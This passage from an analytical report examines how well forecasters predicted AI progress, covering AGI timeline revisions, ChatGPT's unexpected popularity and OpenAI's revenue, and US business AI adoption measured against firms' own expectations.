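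Tenobrus's argument is valid, but it supports a large revision only for someone who had seriously doubted the scaling laws. Suppose a forecaster gives weakly general AI a 50% chance by 2030 if scaling keeps working and 5% if it stops. If the forecaster is already 80% sure that scaling will continue, their overall estimate is 41%, and confirmation raises it by nine points. If they are only 30% sure, their estimate is 18.5%, and confirmation raises it by more than 31 points. The steep drop suggests that many users had given little weight to evidence published two years earlier, or overreacted to its confirmation.

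Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI employee, suggested a simpler reason for the timing. He had not updated his forecast for nearly two years before returning to it in April and May 2022. He attributed his revision mostly to thinking the question through again, but observed that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines". A crowd forecast includes many old opinions like his, so it can change abruptly when people revisit the question, long after the relevant evidence appeared.

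### Cotra's revision

For her 2020 forecast, Cotra built a model that estimated how much compute it would take to train a system with roughly the computing power of a human brain. She then projected how much compute a developer could afford each year, given trends in chip prices, spending and training methods. The model averaged over several estimates of the compute required and gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

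The most important reason was that she changed what she was forecasting. She had originally pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a system that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it could quickly produce better systems. Expensive training on long tasks seemed less necessary for this lower bar, so she gave more weight to simply scaling up language models.

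She also corrected her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. In her model, compute adjusted for better training methods grew about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. At that rate, a tenfold correction equals just under two years of growth.

Other reasons for earlier dates did involve new evidence. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on benchmarks. Cotra also considered evidence for later dates. The Chinchilla results implied that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, and companies had done less with language models commercially than she had expected.

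One reader objected to her use of Chinchilla, arguing that a more efficient way to train models can't make AI harder to build. The disagreement is over whether a transformative system needs a certain number of parameters, in which case the need for more data delays it, or a certain level of performance, in which case more efficient training brings it closer.

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%. The square of that change is 0.04, about a third of the total squared change that a forecast starting at 15% should average by the time it resolves. That is a lot for two years, though not unreasonable. But she had also lowered her threshold for what counts as transformative AI, and part of the increase came from that.

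### Did forecasters overreact, or react late?

Alexander thought that Metaculus users had overreacted to GPT-3, and their reversal supports his view. Publicity does not explain the 2022 drop well, because PaLM and Gato attracted much less public attention than ChatGPT, which hardly changed the forecast date. ChatGPT was also based on a model from early 2022, so it gave informed forecasters little new evidence about capability.

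The researchers' HLMI date, by contrast, barely moved during the six years that produced GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM, then shifted 13 years closer after the year in which ChatGPT became famous. GPT-4 was new evidence, but much of the case for faster progress was available by the summer of 2022. Publicity probably affected when the researchers reconsidered, and their earlier neglect of the evidence helps explain why their date changed so much.

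Cotra recognized pressures in both directions on her own forecast. A large revision would make her earlier judgment look less reasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise her dates too slowly. But most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

Later data suggests that she still revised her date too little. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the model's error to underestimating progress in training methods, which improved efficiency about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she had assumed. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 extension of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

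Cotra could have avoided only part of this error in 2020, because the rate in her main source was also far below threefold a year. That source, a study of image recognition, found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She chose a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. She had also warned that this was the input she had researched least.

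All three series ended with earlier dates than they started with, as one would expect if forecasters had been slow to react. But the series are not independent. All three groups were watching the same few laboratories, so one real surprise could have moved them all. If human-level AI turns out to be decades away, the moves towards earlier dates will look like an overreaction.

### The dates in 2026

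The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts, about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the US public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor.

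The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date under the same assumption was 2047. Including the 20% chance of no agreement by 2100 moves the experts' 50% date from 2050 to roughly 2057.

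LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows a higher cost, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. Yet LEAP's forecast is later than the 2047 date researchers gave for HLMI three years earlier. The two forecasts differ in their respondents, wording and requirement for agreement, so the later date doesn't mean that experts had become more pessimistic.

A better measure of revision comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in both 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Superforecasters had also started below the experts and moved up when forecasting MATH results during the XPT.

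Both groups were too cautious on a question with a clear answer. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that this length would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less.

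Metaculus users expect earlier dates, though for different milestones. In late October 2025, they forecast weakly general AI for October 2027. By June 2026, their forecast had moved to June 2028, still about two years away. A few months later, they forecast weakly general AI for September 2027 and general AI for November 2030, compared with June 2033 for general AI the previous October. These dates also depend on whether anyone runs the required tests, which had worried TemetNosce more than whether AI could pass them.

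In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* with new forecasts of when AI would be superhuman at AI research, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now expected this in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, now one of his co-forecasters, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

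Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance, so a large revision was justified by his own earlier standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argued that people making such changes were often "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. METR's access to internal data, however, gave outsiders a reason to believe claims they might sensibly have discounted when only the companies were making them. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but worried that some people had gone too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

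## Did anyone foresee ChatGPT's popularity and revenue?

ChatGPT's popularity surprised even the people who built it. The highest guess in a betting pool among OpenAI employees was 100,000 users in the first week, but the company reported a million within five days. Revenue in both 2023 and 2024 was also about four times what OpenAI had forecast to investors around the time of the launch. A few people had predicted that chatbots would become popular, but more slowly or with fewer people.

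The contests and surveys covered capability, so the evidence on how popular people expected ChatGPT to be is mostly bets and remarks that journalists reported later.

### What did OpenAI's staff expect?

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. According to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team began building the chatbot in early 2022 to improve language models through people's feedback. Beta testers were unenthusiastic and unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right training data.

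According to a Forbes article quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), OpenAI shelved its general chatbot in the autumn of 2022, then changed its mind in November after the specialized versions had failed to catch on among its own staff. In OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, Lightcap recalls that executives spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT.

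Just before ChatGPT's launch, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and nobody guessed more than 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reports that the president, Greg Brockman, told staff the day before the launch to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes".

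Both stories reached the press about a year later, and the one about the betting pool comes from a single employee. But they are consistent with what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of investors in January 2023. By his account, a response about a tenth as large would have been closer to his expectations. A tenth of a million users is 100,000, which was the highest guess in the pool.

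The figure of one million also comes from OpenAI. Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, could trace it only to a tweet by Altman. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt it, but noted that Altman had a product to promote. OpenAI's technical problems support the claim that demand far exceeded its plans. Brockman recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that every system broke and the login page became a major bottleneck.

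### Why did the people who knew the model best misjudge it?

OpenAI's staff were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a better model that had finished training in about August 2022. Brockman says that whenever the company has a new model, its staff see only flaws in the previous one. He says his "prediction error" was failing to see that people would love GPT-3.5. He was sure that GPT-4 would change the world, and he wanted to release ChatGPT first to test OpenAI's infrastructure. Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* reports that Brockman wrote on the first anniversary of the launch that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

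Most of the public had used neither model, so they compared ChatGPT with older chatbots or had nothing to compare it with. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said in 2023 that people who spend so much time working on the models forget how surprising the models can be to outsiders. Her colleague John Schulman had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become mainstream.

Brockman gave his explanation almost four years after the event, and he may have been making a simple mistake sound more reasonable. But he had told Forbes much the same in early 2023, saying nobody at the company was "that enamored" of the chatbot.

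The tests before launch also gave OpenAI little reason for optimism. It had about 200 testers and had to pay them to use ChatGPT. Brockman says anyone who looked closely could see some signs of demand, but the overall picture was discouraging. A test this small is a poor way to predict mass-market success. If one tester in 20 had loved the product, OpenAI would have had only ten enthusiasts, even though the same share of the world's internet users is more than 200 million people. Testers who work through a company's assignments also can't show how quickly people will recommend a product to their friends.

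There was a recent discouraging example, too. Meta had withdrawn its own chatbot, Galactica, shortly before ChatGPT's launch because it produced inaccurate information.

### Where does "100 million users in two months" come from?

The most famous figure for ChatGPT's growth is the investment bank UBS's estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the estimate in early February. UBS used data from Similarweb, which estimates how many people visit websites.

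*ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that UBS estimated 123 million monthly unique visitors, 116% more than a month earlier. Dividing 123 million by 2.16 gives 57 million for December, the figure that ITIF (2023), a US think tank, attributes to UBS.

Counts of unique visitors differ from counts of registered users because they may include people who never signed in, and may count someone twice if they used both a phone and a laptop. Many visitors were also only trying ChatGPT out. UBS put the average at about 13 million visitors a day, or roughly 400 million daily visits over January's 31 days. Divided among 123 million visitors, that is about three days of use each in the month.

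ChatGPT's growth was probably not a record. UBS's analysts wrote only that they could not recall a faster start for a consumer internet app, but news outlets reported this as a record. Korzekwa found that the mobile game Pokémon GO reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. Downloads are easier to gain than monthly active users, so the comparison slightly favors the game. Pokémon GO also had months of publicity before its release, whereas Korzekwa found no news articles mentioning ChatGPT before its launch.

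In 2025, OpenAI itself reported 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. In 2026, Brockman said ChatGPT had about a billion, and that perhaps a third of the US population used it every week.

### Who expected a mass-market chatbot?

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) made the most detailed early prediction. Kokotajlo wrote it in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, as an imagined history of the next five years. In it, developers fine-tune their models into chatbots in 2022, and people pay for them because they are fun, although they are erratic and not very useful. By 2023 the hype is "insane", and revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so.

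He was right about the general direction and close on the dates. OpenAI's monthly revenue exceeded $100 million at the end of 2023, more than the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated the most expensive training run that year cost. But the company was losing money overall because it had many other costs.

Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 was much less accurate. He expected that chatbots would already have reached most of the people who wanted one and that growth would slow, because he assumed people would use them mainly for fun. OpenAI's study of 1.5 million conversations found that people commonly use ChatGPT to look for information and practical guidance, which gives it a far larger potential audience.

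Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly by 2026. He also thought he had been lucky to get some of the exact years right. His story made dozens of claims, and several important ones were wrong, including the prediction that AI propaganda would increase greatly.

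A day after publishing the story, he added that China's chatbot market already had 10 million active users and was worth $420 million a year in 2021. Those services took more than a week to gain their users, but the figures would have been useful to the bettors at OpenAI because they showed that far more than 100,000 people might want to talk to a chatbot.

Altman had predicted before ChatGPT's launch that chatbots would become popular. In a 2022 conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, which Hoffman published as *AI for the Next Era*, he said that earlier chatbots had been "just too early" and that the idea could now work. He expected very large businesses to use this kind of interface, and thought language models would bring the first serious challenge to Google's search engine in the coming years. Although he foresaw the market for chatbots in general, he was surprised by the success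 of ChatGPT, which he described at launch as an early demo.

According to Fast Company, Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and criticized Google for being too cautious about releasing products. Founding a company is stronger evidence of belief than a remark at a conference, but a founder may accept a 10% chance of success if the potential reward is large enough.

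These examples also come from a search for people who turned out to be right. Without a count of everyone who predicted that some new AI product would soon be popular, we can't tell how much of these people's success was luck.

### How wrong were OpenAI's revenue forecasts?

In late 2022, OpenAI told potential investors to expect revenue of $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, according to *ChatGPT owner OpenAI projects $1 billion in revenue by 2024* (Dastin, Hu and Dave, 2022). The article appeared two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and it is unclear whether OpenAI made the forecast before the launch. Kahn found the same figures in company documents in January 2023.

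Checking the forecast requires distinguishing two measures that news articles often confuse. Calendar-year revenue is what a company takes in from January to December, while annualized revenue is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company is growing quickly, its annualized revenue in December is much higher than its revenue for the year.

| Time | Monthly revenue | Annualized revenue |
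|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | About $17 million | About $0.2 billion |
| August 2023 | Over $80 million | About $1 billion |
| October 2023 | About $108 million | $1.3 billion |
| December 2023 | About $133 million | $1.6 billion |
| August 2024 | $300 million | $3.6 billion |

These figures come from leaked documents and unnamed sources. The amount for August 2023 is from Ghosh's *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue*, the annualized figure for October is from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly tops $1.6B* (2024), and the monthly amount for December is from The Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). Ma's *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (2024) reports the $300 million for August 2024 and a 1,700% rise in monthly revenue since the start of 2023. That is an 18-fold increase,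 so monthly revenue was about $17 million at the start of 2023.

None of these is the revenue for 2023 as a whole, but they allow an estimate. If revenue rose in a straight line between the known months, the total was about $840 million. If it rose by a steady percentage each month, the total was about $790 million. The comparison with the forecast is then as follows:

| Calendar year | OpenAI's forecast | Revenue | Revenue divided by forecast |
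|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 million | About $800 million (estimate) | 4 |
| 2024 | $1 billion | $3.7 billion (expected in September 2024) | 3.7 |

Comparing the $1.6 billion annualized figure with the $200 million forecast would make OpenAI's revenue look eight times as high as expected, which is double the true ratio. In August 2023, Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*, similarly compared the new monthly rate with the forecast of $1 billion a year by 2024. OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion in any twelve months, and by the same interpolation it did not do so until around February 2024.

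OpenAI's forecast was too low almost from the start. Its revenue at the start of 2023 was about $17 million a month, which would have come to $200 million for the year with no further growth. The forecast for growth from 2023 to 2024 was quite good by comparison. OpenAI had expected revenue to grow fivefold, and it grew about 4.6-fold. The revenue forecasts for the two years were too low by nearly the same factor because the second started from the first, so they count as one large error.

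Most of that error probably came from subscriptions. Before February 2023, OpenAI earned its money mainly by charging developers to use its models. It then began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month, which was more popular than the company had expected. ChatGPT accounted for $2.7 billion of the $3.7 billion in revenue expected for 2024. The remaining $1 billion, from OpenAI's other businesses, was about as much as it had once forecast for the whole company.

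Such a large underestimate is more striking because companies seeking investment usually have a reason to forecast too high. Some investors thought even these forecasts were too optimistic. Dastin and colleagues report that several large venture-capital firms declined to invest in 2022 because they doubted that OpenAI could justify a higher valuation or compete with Google. A share sale had recently valued the company at $20 billion, and by December 2023 it was close to completing another at $86 billion.

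OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022, on revenue of $28 million, and expected to lose $5 billion in 2024. The documents that Kahn saw didn't forecast how costs would grow, so investors who relied on them could have underestimated revenue and still overestimated profit.

### Did OpenAI's later forecasts improve?

At the end of 2023, some OpenAI executives expected annualized revenue to reach $5 billion by the end of 2024. The company expected revenue of $3.7 billion for 2024 as a whole, which would have required about $470 million a month from September onward, or $5.7 billion annualized. If OpenAI reached that total, the executives' forecast was about right or slightly low.

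In September 2024 OpenAI forecast revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2029. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times as high as a year earlier. This implies revenue of about $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, consistent with annual revenue at or somewhat above the forecast.

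The forecast for 2029 cannot be judged yet. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Growth of roughly 30% a year would bring it to $100 billion in 2029. Revenue grew far faster than that over the year to November, but it barely changed in the last two months of that year.

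OpenAI had much better evidence for these later forecasts. In 2022 it had never sold a consumer chatbot subscription, but by 2024 it had more than a year of sales to extrapolate from.

### How did Google change its plans?

Google had similar technology before ChatGPT appeared but allowed only a few people to test it. Dastin and colleagues say the company was concerned about harm to users and to its own reputation. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* reports that after the launch, Google declared a "code red" and asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help. Fortune (2023) describes an internal memo instructing one AI team to prioritize a response to ChatGPT. Managers gave the developers 100 days to build a competitor, according to Quartz, which cites a later Wired investigation.

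Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and one day before Microsoft planned to present its new version of Bing. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model Google already had (Fortune, 2023), so Google did not need a technical breakthrough to respond. It had changed its judgment of how many people wanted a chatbot and what it might lose by waiting.

Other developers became more optimistic about sales. In August 2023 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, projected annualized revenue of about $500 million for 2024, and by the end of 2023 it had raised the projection to $850 million.

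Altman's prediction of a serious challenge to Google had come true sooner than he suggested, at least in the view of Google's managers. Despite its late start, Google had Gemini models among the highest-ranked on Chatbot Arena a little over two years later, and Blunt reported in the Wall Street Journal that Google's recovery had led OpenAI to declare a "code red" of its own.

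## Did businesses adopt AI as fast as they expected?

Businesses take longer than individuals to start using AI because they have to find a use for it and fit it into their work. In autumn 2023, only 6.5% of US businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and even that forecast was too high. Their later forecasts were more accurate, and by mid-2026 adoption almost exactly matched what they had expected.

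These figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Since September 2023, the bureau has asked whether each business used AI in the previous two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. The questions cover all AI, not only language models, so a factory that inspects parts with image recognition counts as using AI. The examples on the form are machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition.

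### What firms' answers measure

According to *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys each group every 12 weeks. About 16% replied between September 2023 and February 2024. The bureau weights the replies to represent all private US employers outside farming, but the survey will still overstate adoption if firms that are keen on AI reply more often than similar firms that are not.

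A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record how likely a firm thinks it is to adopt AI. Suppose 100 firms each have a 30% chance of using AI within six months, and all of them know it. Each would sensibly answer no, but about 30 would adopt AI. The survey would greatly underestimate adoption, even though every firm had judged its chances correctly.

The two questions cover different time periods, which can cause the opposite error. A firm that uses AI for one month in every six can truthfully say it will use AI in the next six months and then report no use in most two-week periods. Well-informed firms could therefore look too optimistic.

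Not all respondents are well informed, either. When the Census Bureau tested the questions, some respondents worked in accounting and knew little about their company's technical plans.

### Six-month forecasts and results

The table compares the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that later used it. The last row uses a broader question that the Census Bureau introduced in November 2025.

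| When firms answered | Using AI | Expected to within six months | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.4% (late February 2024) |
| Late February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% (September 2024) |
| Start of 2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% (June 2025) |
| Summer 2025 | 9.7% | 13.7% | No comparable figure |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21.7% (July 2026) |

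The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) gives the first forecast. Firms expected adoption to rise by 2.7 percentage points within six months, to 6.5%, but it rose by 1.6 points. Adoption was still below 6.5% in September 2024, a year after the bureau added the AI questions to its survey.

In the second forecast, reported by Bonney and colleagues, firms expected the adoption rate to rise by 1.2 points between February and September 2024. It rose by about 0.3 points. This result is calculated from a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Allen found that the rate grew by 68%, or 3.9 points, in the year to September 2025, so the rate in September 2024 was about 3.9 / 0.68, or 5.7%.

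Assuming no change would have been more accurate than the firms' forecast that time, and extending the trend would have been less accurate. The adoption rate had risen from 3.7% to 5.4% in under six months, and another half-year at that pace would have taken it above 7%. Firms correctly expected growth to slow, but it slowed more than they expected. With about 27,000 replies in each two-week period, sampling error alone is roughly 0.3 points either way, so the actual gain may have been noise. The forecast's 0.9-point error is probably too large to be noise.

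The third forecast was about right. According to Allen, around 9% of firms planned to use AI in the first half of 2025, and adoption had reached about that level by the end of June. The last forecast comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The actual result comes from a WeWork analysis of the Census data, which Poets&Quants for Undergrads reported in *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

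Firms' expectations helped predict the pace of adoption, even when firms overestimated its level. Across the four forecasts that can be compared with a result, firms were off by an average of about 0.6 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by about 1.9. Firms expected the smallest gain before the period when adoption grew least, and the largest before the period when it grew most.

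### Did firms learn to forecast?

Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) made this comparison more thoroughly in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from July 2026. They compared the share of firms in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. They found that adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations, a pattern they call a learning curve.

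According to the trade publication TechInformed, the paper shows that firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. The Census Bureau's published national figures show much higher growth over a similar period, about 71% expected and 42% actual. The two calculations may differ because they treat industries and quarters differently. In both, adoption grew only about half to three-fifths as much as firms had expected.

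For the fourth quarter of 2025, TechInformed reports an expected AI adoption rate of just over 20% and an actual rate of just over 21% two quarters later.

BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found an average prediction error of less than two percentage points, with large differences between industries. A two-point error is small for an industry where a third of firms use AI, but it could be larger than the actual adoption rate in construction or agriculture, where Bonney and colleagues found that 1.4% of firms used AI in early 2024.

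The best evidence that firms foresaw a change a trend line would have missed comes from Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. He had also worked on the 2024 Census paper. In August 2024, the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb, while actual use stayed on its old path. Actual use sped up about six months later, in early 2025. Firms had anticipated the timing of the change, even if they underestimated its size for a while.

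It is less clear that firms got better at forecasting. Their forecasts would have gone from too high to too low to about right, as they did, if firms had kept expecting steady gains while actual growth slowed and then sped up. BEA says a longer series is needed to confirm the improvement. Individual firms' errors can also cancel out in the national totals. If 22% of firms expect to use AI and 22% later do, some of those users may not have planned to, while other firms' plans fell through.

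Differences between industries can also be hard to tell from noise. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services firms underestimated growth in AI use between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. AI use in finance started at about 30%, by Allen's figures, and Goldschlag reports that the industry expected a rise of about three percentage points. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives 33.9% for early May 2026, about one point more than expected. Goldschlag puts the standard error of such industry figures at one to three points.

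### A longer extrapolation

Firms in the survey forecast only six months ahead. The Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) calculated in December 2024 that, if the survey's trends continued, adoption would take another six years to reach 25% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 15 years among firms with fewer than five.

Adoption among the smallest firms had been rising by about 0.04 to 0.05 percentage points every two weeks. Over the year to September 2025, the rate for all firms rose by 3.9 points, or 0.15 points every two weeks. At that pace, a rise from 6% to 25% would take about five years rather than 15. Adoption among the smallest firms may have grown at a somewhat different pace, but more than half of US firms have fewer than five employees, so these firms strongly affect the overall figure.

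The bureau calculated what would happen if the trend continued, but did not predict that it would. Still, the trend covered just over a year, during a period of slow growth, and firms' answers had already begun to suggest faster adoption when the bureau published the calculation.

### The change of wording in November 2025

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions". The measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17.3%, although firms' behavior had hardly changed.

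European data help explain the jump. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of AI-using firms in the European Union use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. Allen found that the new US wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, where a company might use AI to write advertisements but not on the assembly line.

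Firms appear to have overestimated how soon they would use AI, once the change in survey wording is taken into account. In the summer of 2025, 13.7% expected to be using it within six months, according to *AI adoption stalls in large enterprises as doubts grow over returns*. About 18% said they were using it early the next year, but the new wording had raised the measured rate by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing 18% by 1.7 gives about 10.6% under the old wording, which would make the forecast about three points too high. Without that adjustment, the forecast looks about four points too low.

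That conversion is only an estimate, because it assumes the factor stayed the same. If it is roughly right, firms made an accurate forecast, then a large overestimate, then another accurate forecast, so their accuracy did not improve steadily.

### Why do surveys of AI use disagree?

By the end of 2025, estimates of AI adoption in the United States ranged from 18% to 78%. Allen compared three surveys, and Bonney and colleagues calculated a second figure from the Census data by counting each firm in proportion to its number of employees:

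| Survey | What the figure measures | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm uses AI | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses language models, according to executives | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | 78% |

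Generative AI means systems that produce text, images or other content, including language models.

The AI adoption rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts firms or workers. Imagine 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 1% of firms, but about half of all workers work for a firm that uses it. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers.

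This difference explains only part of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' figure, though Allen thinks it probably explains much of it. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census data by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Most of the rest must come from who answers, how they understand the question, and which firms take part.

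Executives may know about more of their firm's AI use than the person who fills in a Census form, and Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report it. Census respondents may leave out minor uses or not realize that software their firm buys contains AI. Bonney and colleagues designed the original question to capture significant use, so they intended some of these omissions.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured adoption. Economists at the St. Louis Fed projected that about 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, based on the relationship in Europe between using AI in production and using it for other purposes. When the Census Bureau later asked a broader question, it found only half that share. The economists suggest that the European survey gets more positive answers because it lists eight specific technologies, while the US form asks a general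 question with a few examples.

These percentages don't show how much people use AI. About 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI Use by Small Businesses* counts a small firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for an AI service. That includes firms that subscribed for one month and then stopped, but excludes firms that have only used free tools, even if they use them every day.

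### Which firms adopted AI?

By May 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. But in surveys from 2023 and 2024, the smallest firms were more likely to use AI than firms with 5 to 99 employees, though less likely than the largest.

Large firms attract the most attention but barely affect the national adoption rate. They make up 0.9% of firms, so a 37% adoption rate among them contributes only about a third of a percentage point. They also make up only about 2% of the sample, or roughly 440 of the 20,000 replies in a typical two-week period, so a single reading for them could easily be three points too high or too low. Sampling error could therefore easily produce a two-point fall between two readings, yet in the summer of 2025 commentators took a fall from about 14% to 12% among large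 firms as a sign that adoption had stalled. Overall adoption was still rising at the time.

Adoption varied by industry at least as much as by firm size. In early 2024, it ranged from 1.4% in construction and agriculture to 18.1% in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications. In May 2026, the information sector was still ahead at 39.7%, compared with about 14% in retail. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

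In the 2026 data, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. An accurate forecast of how many firms would use AI could therefore be a poor guide to how much their work would change.

### Did AI do what firms wanted it to do?

Highfill and Samuels also checked whether firms' reasons for adopting AI matched later data on each industry's output, inputs and productivity. In a 2019 Census survey, firms that had used AI between 2016 and 2018 most often said they adopted it to improve quality or reliability, upgrade outdated processes, automate labor or expand their range of products.

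Expectations matched outcomes most clearly for expansion, as industries where firms more often wanted to offer new goods or services had relatively faster productivity growth. But in industries where firms wanted to automate labor, labor's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount. These industries used more capital and bought fewer services from other firms.

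This is a weak test of whether AI worked as intended. The Census Bureau found that only 3.2% of businesses used AI in 2018, so even large benefits for those firms might not show up in industry-wide figures. Those firms also adopted AI before GPT-3 existed, so their experience may not apply to language models.

### What consultants' surveys and scenarios predicted

Consultancies published bolder expectations. In a 2023 McKinsey survey, three-quarters of respondents expected AI to cause significant or disruptive change in their industries within three years, according to AEI's *The Generative AI Revolution Is Underway*. Bonney and colleagues consider the sample in McKinsey's 2023 survey unrepresentative.

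Later answers from executives give little sign of such disruption. *Firm Data on AI*, a survey of executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their own firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The comparison is inexact because a few firms can transform an industry while most notice little change in their own results. Still, if three-quarters of industries had undergone major change, more than a tenth of executives would probably have noticed an effect.

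The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Yet they too expected its important effects to come in the next three years, including an average productivity gain of 1.4%.

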